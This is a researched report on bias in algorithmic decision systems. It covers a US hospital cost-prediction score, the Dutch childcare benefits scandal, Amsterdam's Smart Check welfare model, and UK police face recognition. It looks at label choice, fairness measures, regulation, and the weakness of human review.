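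*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), which also examines care management, argues that the choice of inputs matters too when the label is biased. Developers normally add any input that improves accuracy. But if the label is cost, an input may improve accuracy simply by revealing who has easy access to care.

### Why the usual checks missed it

The model did not use race as an input, so checking its inputs would not have revealed the bias. Testing its accuracy would not have revealed it either, because the test would have compared predicted cost with actual cost, and the model predicted cost well for both groups. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) concludes that the model would have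 passed conventional validity checks, because cost is a well-measured and reliable indicator of how much care people use.

A comparison of selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the score identified automatically, so it selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have calculated an impact ratio of about 0.63 for white patients and might have concluded that the software was biased against them. Black patients also had higher average costs ($8,442 against $7,540). But they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for white patients, so only a comparison that accounted for illness would have revealed the problem.

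Doctors reviewed many of the patients before enrolment, so they could have corrected the score. Of the people who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have produced 26.9%. The paper concludes that doctors undid a small part of the bias, but the small difference from random choice hardly establishes that.

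Checking whether a label is distorted does not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes a statistical method that used the records of 1,024 patients, half Black and half white, to identify cost as the distorted label. But someone has to suspect the label first and have a better measure of need to compare it with.

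### Regulators' response

The researchers worked with the manufacturer without pay, while its parent company, UnitedHealth, defended the product in public. UnitedHealth told the Star Tribune that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the bias came from using predicted cost as a measure of illness.

On 25 October 2019, the day after the study came out online, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, demanding that the company show the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. In the letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". Neither department appears to have announced an outcome.

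Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not apply this ban to "patient care decision support tools" until its final rule in the Federal Register (2024). Hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits, and then to reduce the risk that using them will lead to discrimination. A hospital searching only for tools that use race would have missed the cost score, which left race out, but the rule would still have covered the score because it used age and sex.

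In issuing the rule, HHS declined to prescribe particular steps for hospitals to reduce the risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, and said it would judge complaints case by case, taking into account an organisation's size and resources. It also rejected proposals to place the duty on developers, according to *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. A separate federal rule requires certain developers of health software to disclose information about their tools.

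This division of responsibility does not fit the Obermeyer case well. A large hospital could have found the disparity because it held both the scores and the medical records, but it could not have changed the label in a commercial product. A small clinic probably could not have done either.

Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025. By then HHS had removed several online compliance resources and begun a major reorganisation, leaving its enforcement plans unclear, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The ruling did not affect the section on decision tools, and in June HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rule's other provisions remain in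 force.

Hospitals therefore still appear to have this duty in late 2026, but HHS might not enforce it against a score like this one. The cost score harmed Black patients with no sign of intent, and in July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability, which covers unintentional discrimination, in its rules under Title VI (HHS, 2026). Section 1557 builds on Title VI, the civil rights law for federally funded programmes.

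### When the model can read the patient's race

The cost score was calculated without race, but language models often receive this information because doctors' notes and patients' questions may mention it. Researchers can test its influence directly by giving a model the same case twice and changing only the patient's group. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (2026) uses this design and points out that it can show that the change affected the answer, but not why.

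*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social or demographic description, and collected 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for those described as having a high income.

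This is closer to disparate treatment than anything in the cost score, because stating the patient's group changed the advice. It can also lead to more care rather than less. A Black patient who has an unnecessary invasive procedure on a model's advice bears its risks and perhaps its cost. The test used written cases, so it cannot show how often doctors would have followed the advice, and developers have since released much newer models.

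The pattern of bias also varies between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care by Chinese large language models* (2025) tested three Chinese systems and found that Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to under-represent ethnic minorities when it wrote practice cases for medical students. Qwen suggested less pain medication for women. A hospital that has tested one model on one task would therefore need to test again before changing the model or the task.

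## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands: the childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Unlike the cost score in US hospitals, which never used a patient's race, the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefit claims used citizenship directly. Officials also searched for fraud by nationality and enforced a repayment rule under which a small mistake could cost a family tens of thousands of euros. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Even Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which focuses on the model, treats it as a small but important part of what went wrong, though many people remember the scandal as the work of a racist algorithm.

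### How the risk model picked claims

Dutch parents who work or study can get back part of their childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest families. About 583,000 households receive the benefit. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance, using parents' own estimates, and does most of its checking afterwards. In 2013 it emerged that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed housing and healthcare benefits in their names and sent them home. Politicians already wanted tougher action on benefit fraud, and this case increased the pressure for it.

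The benefits office began using its "risk classification model" the same year. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reconstructed how the model worked from internal documents and interviews in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see which indicators had produced a score. A high score could delay payment, and the office usually asked the parent for documents.

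One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Foreign citizenship raised the score, though not enough on its own to produce a high one. This is much closer to disparate treatment than anything in COMPAS or the cost score, because the model used citizenship itself as an input. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since two applications that differed only in citizenship would have received different scores.

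The benefits office had a legitimate reason to look at nationality, because a foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully. But the citizenship indicator did not measure lawful residence. To measure it, the data protection authority suggested an indicator of whether the applicant was Dutch, was an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or had a valid residence permit. Because this alternative was available, the authority found the citizenship indicator unnecessary and discriminatory. The office removed it in October 2018, but only because retraining had shown that it no longer improved the predictions.

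The model counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch, so its nationality indicator cannot explain why the affair hit so many Dutch citizens from migrant families. The model may also have selected fairly few people. One employee told investigators that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications from each monthly run. At that rate, they would have checked about 3,100 applications over the 31 months, starting in March 2016, for which records document the indicator. The office described a broader rule, under which officials checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then those with the next highest scores. Even so, the model is unlikely to have selected most of the families who were harmed.

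### What officials did without the model

Officials also singled out foreigners by searching the tax authority's databases. In July 2013 the benefits office ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to spot groups whose claims were rising. An employee later deleted the results, so the data protection authority could not establish how officials had used them. After a tip about organised fraud, officials looked up the nationalities of the people involved, including second nationalities, and treated a shared nationality as a possible sign of a conspiracy. They ran 213 such searches between May 2018 and February 2019.

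In 2014, an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality, though the alert concerned only about 2% of them. Officials ran a similar search on Bulgarians. Both searches included people who were also Dutch citizens. Amnesty reports that officials also picked out families with Caribbean roots by hand and called them an "Antillean nest".

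A special anti-fraud team targeted whole groups of parents through their childcare providers. The *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, describes the team's "80/20 approach", under which it assumed that 80% of the parents it dealt with were dishonest and accepted that the other 20% would suffer too. In its best-known case, CAF 11, the team investigated a childminding agency and stopped the benefits of the families who used it, but eventually found no fraud.

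These practices may also have affected the model. If officials checked foreigners more often, they would have found a larger share of foreigners' mistakes, and the training examples would have made foreign citizenship look riskier than it was. The published findings do not show how large this effect was.

### All or nothing

Article 26 of the benefits law said that a parent who had to pay money back owed "the entire amount of the recovery". This could mean only that a parent who received €100 too much must return the full €100. The tax authority took it to mean that a parent who could not prove every hour of care, or every euro of their own contribution, had to return the whole year's benefit.

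Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the state pays €9,600 and the parents must pay €400. The parents can prove they paid only €300. If the benefit covered 96% of the €9,900 paid, they would be entitled to €9,504 and have to repay €96. Under the "all or nothing" approach, they would have to repay all €9,600, a hundred times as much. Repayment demands could go back five years, and poorer families owed more because they had received larger benefits.

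If parents owed more than €3,000 and officials had labelled them fraudsters, the tax authority automatically recorded them as acting with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in instalments. Between 2012 and 2019 the authority put this label on 25,000 to 35,000 people. According to the Venice Commission, it was unjustified in 94% of cases. The authority also had a financial motive, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its anti-fraud work.

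Families fell into debt and lost jobs and homes, and some broke up. Low-income families and people from migrant backgrounds suffered disproportionately. The model could flag a claim for review, but an official decided whether to call it fraud, and the repayment rule determined the size of the debt. Removing the citizenship indicator in 2013 would have made the selection fairer but would not have reduced the debts.

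### From the first warnings to the government's fall

*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), by the Dutch parliament's Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, was the main investigation of the political decisions. The use of nationality in risk profiles was outside the committee's remit, and it left that question to the data protection authority. The dates below come mainly from the committee's and the authority's investigations and from the Venice Commission.

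| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommends a hardship clause for unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refuses. |
| August 2012 | The data protection authority advises the government to stop recording Dutch citizens' second nationalities. |
| 2013 | The risk model and the anti-fraud team begin work. In August, civil servants at the social affairs ministry warn that full repayment is a heavy punishment for unwitting parents. |
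| 2017 | The tax authority's chief legal adviser warns of serious problems in an internal memo. In August the National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families. |
| October 2018 | The benefits office drops the citizenship indicator. |
| 23 October 2019 | The highest administrative court abandons "all or nothing". |
| July 2020 | A law extends the hardship clause. The data protection authority reports that the use of nationality was discriminatory. |
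| 17 December 2020 | Parliament's committee publishes *Ongekend onrecht*. |
| 15 January 2021 | The government apologises and resigns. |

The problem began with the law. In 2004 the cabinet argued that the benefits office had to run like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it. Parliament considered adding a general hardship clause but passed the law without one. Van Nispen (2024), presenting the results of a second parliamentary inquiry as its chair, also blamed lawmakers for leaving the meaning of Article 26 unclear.

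Parents who complained could reach only a call centre, and from 2013 internal instructions apparently told staff not to help them. When parents asked which document was missing, the tax authority often refused to say. Some went to court and won, but the authority appealed, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. Internal instructions also seem to have been missing from the files judges received. The parliamentary committee concluded that the law did not require such harsh treatment and that the courts failed to protect citizens. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, made the same criticism in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

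Warnings from inside government also had little effect. Responsibility was split between the social affairs ministry, which set childcare policy, and the finance ministry, which ran the payments. Officials treated the Ombudsman's report as criticism of an isolated case they had already dealt with. The 2019 briefings for the junior finance minister omitted the legal adviser's memo, and parliament did not receive the memo's full text until December 2020.

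Nobody outside the tax authority could easily have found out about the citizenship indicator, and the authority misled the regulator that asked. After a tip in April 2017, the data protection authority asked about dual nationality. In July the head of the tax authority replied that it held no such data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The benefits office did not correct this reply until April 2019. A parent's appeal was unlikely to reveal the indicator, because it concerned missing paperwork and even the official handling the claim did not know why the model had selected it.

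### Fines and compensation

The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021): €750,000 for keeping Dutch citizens' second nationalities, €1 million for the citizenship indicator and €1 million for the searches by nationality. The authority set the last two amounts above the normal ceiling for such offences because the practices were discriminatory, and it took the false statements into account.

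A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 for a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). The list covered more than childcare benefits, but some of the same parents were on it (DutchNews.nl, 2022). Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for 'unprecedented' GDPR violation* reports that, according to the tax authority's own research, staff were instructed to judge the risk of fraud partly by nationality and appearance. Because both fines were imposed on a government department, taxpayers paid them, and the parents received nothing from either.

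Compensation has been far more expensive. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received the money, at a cost of at least €570 million. The Council of State then warned that the plans lacked coordination and advised the government against making hasty promises, according to NL Times' *Council of State concerned compensation scheme for child benefits scandal victims will fail* (2021). Amnesty objected that a flat sum did not redress the discrimination itself.

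Almost 70,000 parents had applied for compensation when registration closed at the end of 2023. In December 2024 Sandra Palmen, the legal adviser who had written the 2017 memo, became the junior minister in charge of compensation. The government was still assessing individual losses in 2025, and with so many claims, some parents were probably still waiting in 2026.

### Whether the lesson carried over

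In February 2020, almost a year before the government fell, a court in The Hague stopped another Dutch system. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud, and the authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because outsiders could not check how the system worked. It noted the danger of discrimination but did not require proof of it. The claimants therefore avoided the problem Jeffrey Ewert faced in Canada, where his constitutional claims failed because nobody had collected the evidence needed to show bias.

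The SyRI judgment did not prompt a thorough search for similar systems, and DUO, the agency that pays student grants, kept using a risk profile for more than three years afterwards. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used the profile to decide which students to visit at home to check that they had really left their parents' house. The profile did not include nationality or ethnicity, but it assigned more risk to younger students, those in vocational education and those living near their parents, and these characteristics acted as proxies for a migrant background. The education minister apologised in March 2024, and the government later set aside about €61 million to repay some 10,000 students. Checking only whether the profile used nationality would have missed this problem, which showed up in the outcomes.

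Rotterdam had similar trouble with a welfare fraud model, which it stopped using in 2021 after criticism from its own court of audit. In 2023 the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports examined the model and found it biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city said it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. In May 2026 a commission was still warning of discrimination in data-driven fraud profiling and urging a halt to the practice, according to NL Times' *Recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

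### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. One of its policy advisers later said the city had learned from earlier scandals. Caseworkers review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people for investigation and find a higher share of real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

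*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) is the fullest account of the city's model. It grew out of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims. Its designers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city consulted its data protection officer, an independent privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. It also listed the project in a public register of algorithms.

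The Participation Council, a group of 15 welfare recipients and advocates who advise the city, persuaded the designers to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The training data had a weakness that no choice of inputs could fix. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

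The city tested the model in May 2022 on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse obtained these results for the original model:

| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
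| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the fourth, the same conflict between fairness measures as in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers were instead more likely to investigate Dutch applicants and women without cause.

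### Reweighting and the live pilot

To correct the model, the city gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants who had been worth investigating and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants.

Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. Counting each of those 40 as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 as 0.83 gives both groups about 50 problem cases. Swapping the weights for the remaining applicants gives each group about 50 clean cases too. The model can then no longer improve its predictions just by guessing from a combination of inputs who is non-Western.

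This required data on each applicant's nationality, which the city had. Doing the same for ethnicity would have been harder, because EU law restricts the use of ethnicity data even to test for bias.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between the two groups, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing whole groups could still leave subgroups such as migrant women worse off. The city nevertheless stated in its entry on Overheid.nl that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

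The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, between June and August 2023 according to Lighthouse. The model sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted it. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

Lighthouse suspects that the threshold, a score of 0.56, was too low because problem cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but a low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may partly explain it. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap that wide would arise by chance about one time in six. The pilot is therefore better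 evidence that the correction was unreliable than that the model had developed a lasting bias against women.

The team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social policy in the city government, stopped the project that November. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

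### Did the safeguards work?

Amsterdam's safeguards arguably worked. The city tested for bias before and during live use, published what it was doing and ended the live use within months, after scoring about 1,600 applications. The national benefits office had used its citizenship indicator for at least two and a half years and dropped it for reasons unrelated to fairness. Amsterdam also gave journalists the model and ran their tests on its own data, though it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

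De Zwart and the Participation Council concluded instead that the city should never have built the model. If the Council's 3% figure is right, only about 48 of the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent, and no fairness test assesses whether finding them justifies scoring everyone else. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake by that system might lead to an unnecessary letter, but not to a visit from an investigator. Amnesty wants a ban on self-learning algorithms in government decisions that significantly affect people. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

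The safeguards showed through testing that Smart Check did not work as intended, but they could not settle whether the city should be profiling applicants at all. The city council, which might have debated that question, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was set to begin. Stopping Smart Check did not end the discrimination, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times.

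## Police face recognition: a biased UK database search and wrongful arrests in the United States

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias and shut it down after disappointing results in live use. British police leaders also learned from a test that the face recognition system they relied on was biased. Raising one setting in the software greatly reduced the bias, and they ordered that change in autumn 2024. They reversed it a month later, after forces complained that their searches were producing too few leads.

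### How a face search works

Police often have a picture of someone they cannot name, perhaps from a shop camera, a doorbell or a witness's phone. Software converts the face in this picture, which police call the probe image, into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers for every photograph in a reference database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software lists the highest-scoring photographs as candidates, usually leaving out any below a threshold. A trained operator looks through the candidates, and if one face seems right, an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence.

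A similarity score ranks how closely two pictures resemble each other on a scale particular to the software that produced it. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that both pictures show the same person, and it can't be compared with a 0.8 from another company's product. The chance that a candidate is the right person also depends on whether the database contains the person police are looking for, because if it doesn't, every candidate is wrong, however high the score.

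UK police run these searches on the Police National Database, using software from the company Cognitec. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, describes the system in its *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The database holds about 19 million searchable custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month. Police call this retrospective facial recognition, to distinguish it from live cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. Many people in the database were never charged, as Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*. Their photographs can therefore come up as possible matches in later searches.

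### How a single threshold can produce bias

A search can treat groups differently even when the threshold is the same for everyone, because pictures of two different people may tend to score higher in one group than in another. Suppose police search for people who are not in the database and record the highest score from each search. In group A, these scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.05. In group B, the curve has the same width but an average of 0.70.

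| Threshold | Group A: searches with a false candidate | Group B: searches with a false candidate | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16% | 50% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 0.9 | almost none | 0.003% | very large, but hardly matters |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 worsens the ratio of false matches between the groups, but it prevents false matches for far more people in group B than in group A. At 0.9, false matches almost disappear for both groups. A higher threshold also makes the software leave out some correct matches, especially when the probe image is poor. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how many innocent people from each group will appear on candidate lists and how many offenders the search will miss.

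### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the Cognitec software. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes a trial with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people. The researchers photographed them in custody style and in more casual settings, and the volunteers also took selfies. The reference database contained about 180,000 photographs, nearly all of them real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, with roughly equal numbers of white, Black and Asian men and women.

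In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the person in the probe image. With no threshold, the software ranked that person first in 3,510 of those searches. It could therefore recognise people from every group almost perfectly when they were in the database.

The differences appeared in another 3,914 searches, for which the researchers took the volunteer's own picture out of the database. Any candidate was then a mistake. The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, the share of these searches that returned at least one candidate above the threshold. (It resembles the false positive rate in the COMPAS dispute, but counts searches instead of defendants.)

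| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

With the threshold at 0.8, searches for people who were not in this database returned at least one false candidate about 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and about 0.4% for Black men, so an audit that looked only at race would have missed that the problem was concentrated among Black women. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

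Chance is not a credible explanation for the gap between white volunteers and the others, but the exact ratios are much less certain. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as the rate itself and probably reflects a single false match, so the calculation that Black people's rate was about 140 times as high deserves little weight. The test included only 60 Black women, and their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

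At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives in any group, but it missed more correct matches. It found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. Missed matches mainly harm victims, because the police may fail to identify their attackers, and might also delay identifying a missing person.

The Home Office and the police have refused to disclose the threshold they use. But the Home Office's *Summary* gives a rate of correct matches of over 99% at that threshold. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.8 or lower, which suggests that police were using a threshold at which the disparities were large. The *Summary* describes the disparities as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

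### From the test to real searches

The test photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, but police often have only a blurred still from a security camera. Poor image quality can change the scores of both correct and false matches, so error rates at a given threshold may be quite different in practice.

The real database is also about a hundred times larger, which gives each search many more chances to find a lookalike. The laboratory's test database was balanced, but the real one probably isn't. White men made up about 69% of the arrests the laboratory used in one calculation, and Black women about 1%. A search for a white man in the national database may therefore cover far more photographs of similar people than it did in the test. That could narrow the gap between groups even while increasing the total number of false candidates. The test results are not enough to estimate the size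 of either effect.

A false match harms the person in the database who resembles the person in the probe image, and the two usually belong to the same group. To see who would appear on the lists, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales. Black and Asian people then made up about 18% of those searched for. But they made up about 56% of the top-ranked false candidates with a threshold of 0.7, and 37% with no threshold. The 56% figure is partly due to the balanced database, in which two-thirds of the photographs showed Black or Asian people.

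This exercise also showed that the choice of whom to search for can affect the result more than the software's bias. In South Wales, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those whom officers selected for face checks in the street in 2025, but about 7% of the population, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

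The laboratory tested the software, but not whether operators and investigators reject false candidates. If they rejected all of them, the disparity on the lists would not affect the public. Much of the argument in Britain has therefore been about how well these human checks work.

### A higher threshold, for a month

The Home Office had some warning before the laboratory's work. After it upgraded the search software in 2021, its own tests showed seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and varying performance across racial groups. Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that uncovered internal police documents.

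The documents show that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that a laboratory review had found more incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered that the threshold for a match be raised to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a tactic they had found effective now "returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed the decision the following month.

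At 25,000 searches a month, a fall of that size would mean about 10,500 fewer searches that return any candidate. But a potential match is only a face that scores above the threshold. The published accounts of the documents do not include how many of the missing candidates were the right person, so readers cannot judge from them what the police lost.

There are reasons to think that many of the lost candidates were not correct matches. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated every false positive and reduced correct matches by only 7 percentage points. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that about 2% of searches led to a positive match, far below the 56% of searches across the UK that produced a potential match. But correct matches from poor camera footage tend to score lower than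 those from the laboratory's good photographs, so the higher threshold probably removed more real offenders than one would expect from the test. The police could have settled the question by checking a sample of the lost candidates against the outcomes of their investigations.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, did not know about the bias for over a year. It found out only in late November 2025, days before the Home Office published the laboratory's report. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In both the UK and the Netherlands, the regulator depended on the organisation it regulated to tell it about the problem, although the Home Office, unlike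 the Dutch tax authority, is not known to have given its regulator a false answer.

### The argument over human review

The police and the Home Office defend the searches by saying that a match is only a lead. Two people are supposed to examine it, and officers must find other evidence before acting. On this view, a false candidate takes up a few minutes of an operator's time, whereas a missed match could leave a rapist free. As of November 2025, police had reported no wrongful arrests from these database searches, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the chiefs' council, says the police remain committed to using the technology ethically and proportionately.

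The accuracy of live cameras, which supporters can also cite, is weak evidence about a search of 19 million custody images, because the cameras compare faces with a watchlist and use different thresholds. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. But a live camera wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a London anti-knife-crime campaigner, who says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police.

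Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, objects that convenience is a poor reason to override fundamental rights and doubts the argument would survive in court. In British law, a threshold that applies to everyone but produces more false suspects in some ethnic groups may be indirect discrimination. Its legality would depend on whether catching more offenders justified the setting, and the police would presumably need better evidence of that than a count of potential matches. Charlie Whelton of Liberty (2025), a civil liberties group, called the decision to keep using a system known to be biased "deeply troubling".

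The absence of reported wrongful arrests offers limited reassurance, because an innocent person whom officers question and release may never learn that a face search was the reason. Nobody knows how many such people there are. Human review is also a weaker check here than in most police work. The software selects the faces most like the suspect's from among millions, so the reviewer sees only unusually good lookalikes.

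### The inspection and the promised law

When it published the test in December 2025, the Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects the police in England and Wales, to examine the system. The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026 that some investigators had not sought further corroboration, although the department's *Summary* had stated that they "always seek additional corroborative lines of enquiry". According to Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Others made too few checks before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the results that they acted inappropriately.

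The inspectors also confirmed that the software was more likely to wrongly flag ethnic minority people. They found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces, and forces keeping custody photographs they should have deleted. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. They also found that police did not always record their searches, which makes a wrong match harder to trace. The 74% may not be directly comparable with the 56% of 2024, but it is no evidence that forces went back to the stricter setting.

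In 2025 the inspectorate had itself urged forces to make full use of these searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The data regulator's audits of five forces pointed to similar weaknesses in 2026. They found poorer compliance in retrospective searching than in live use, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*.

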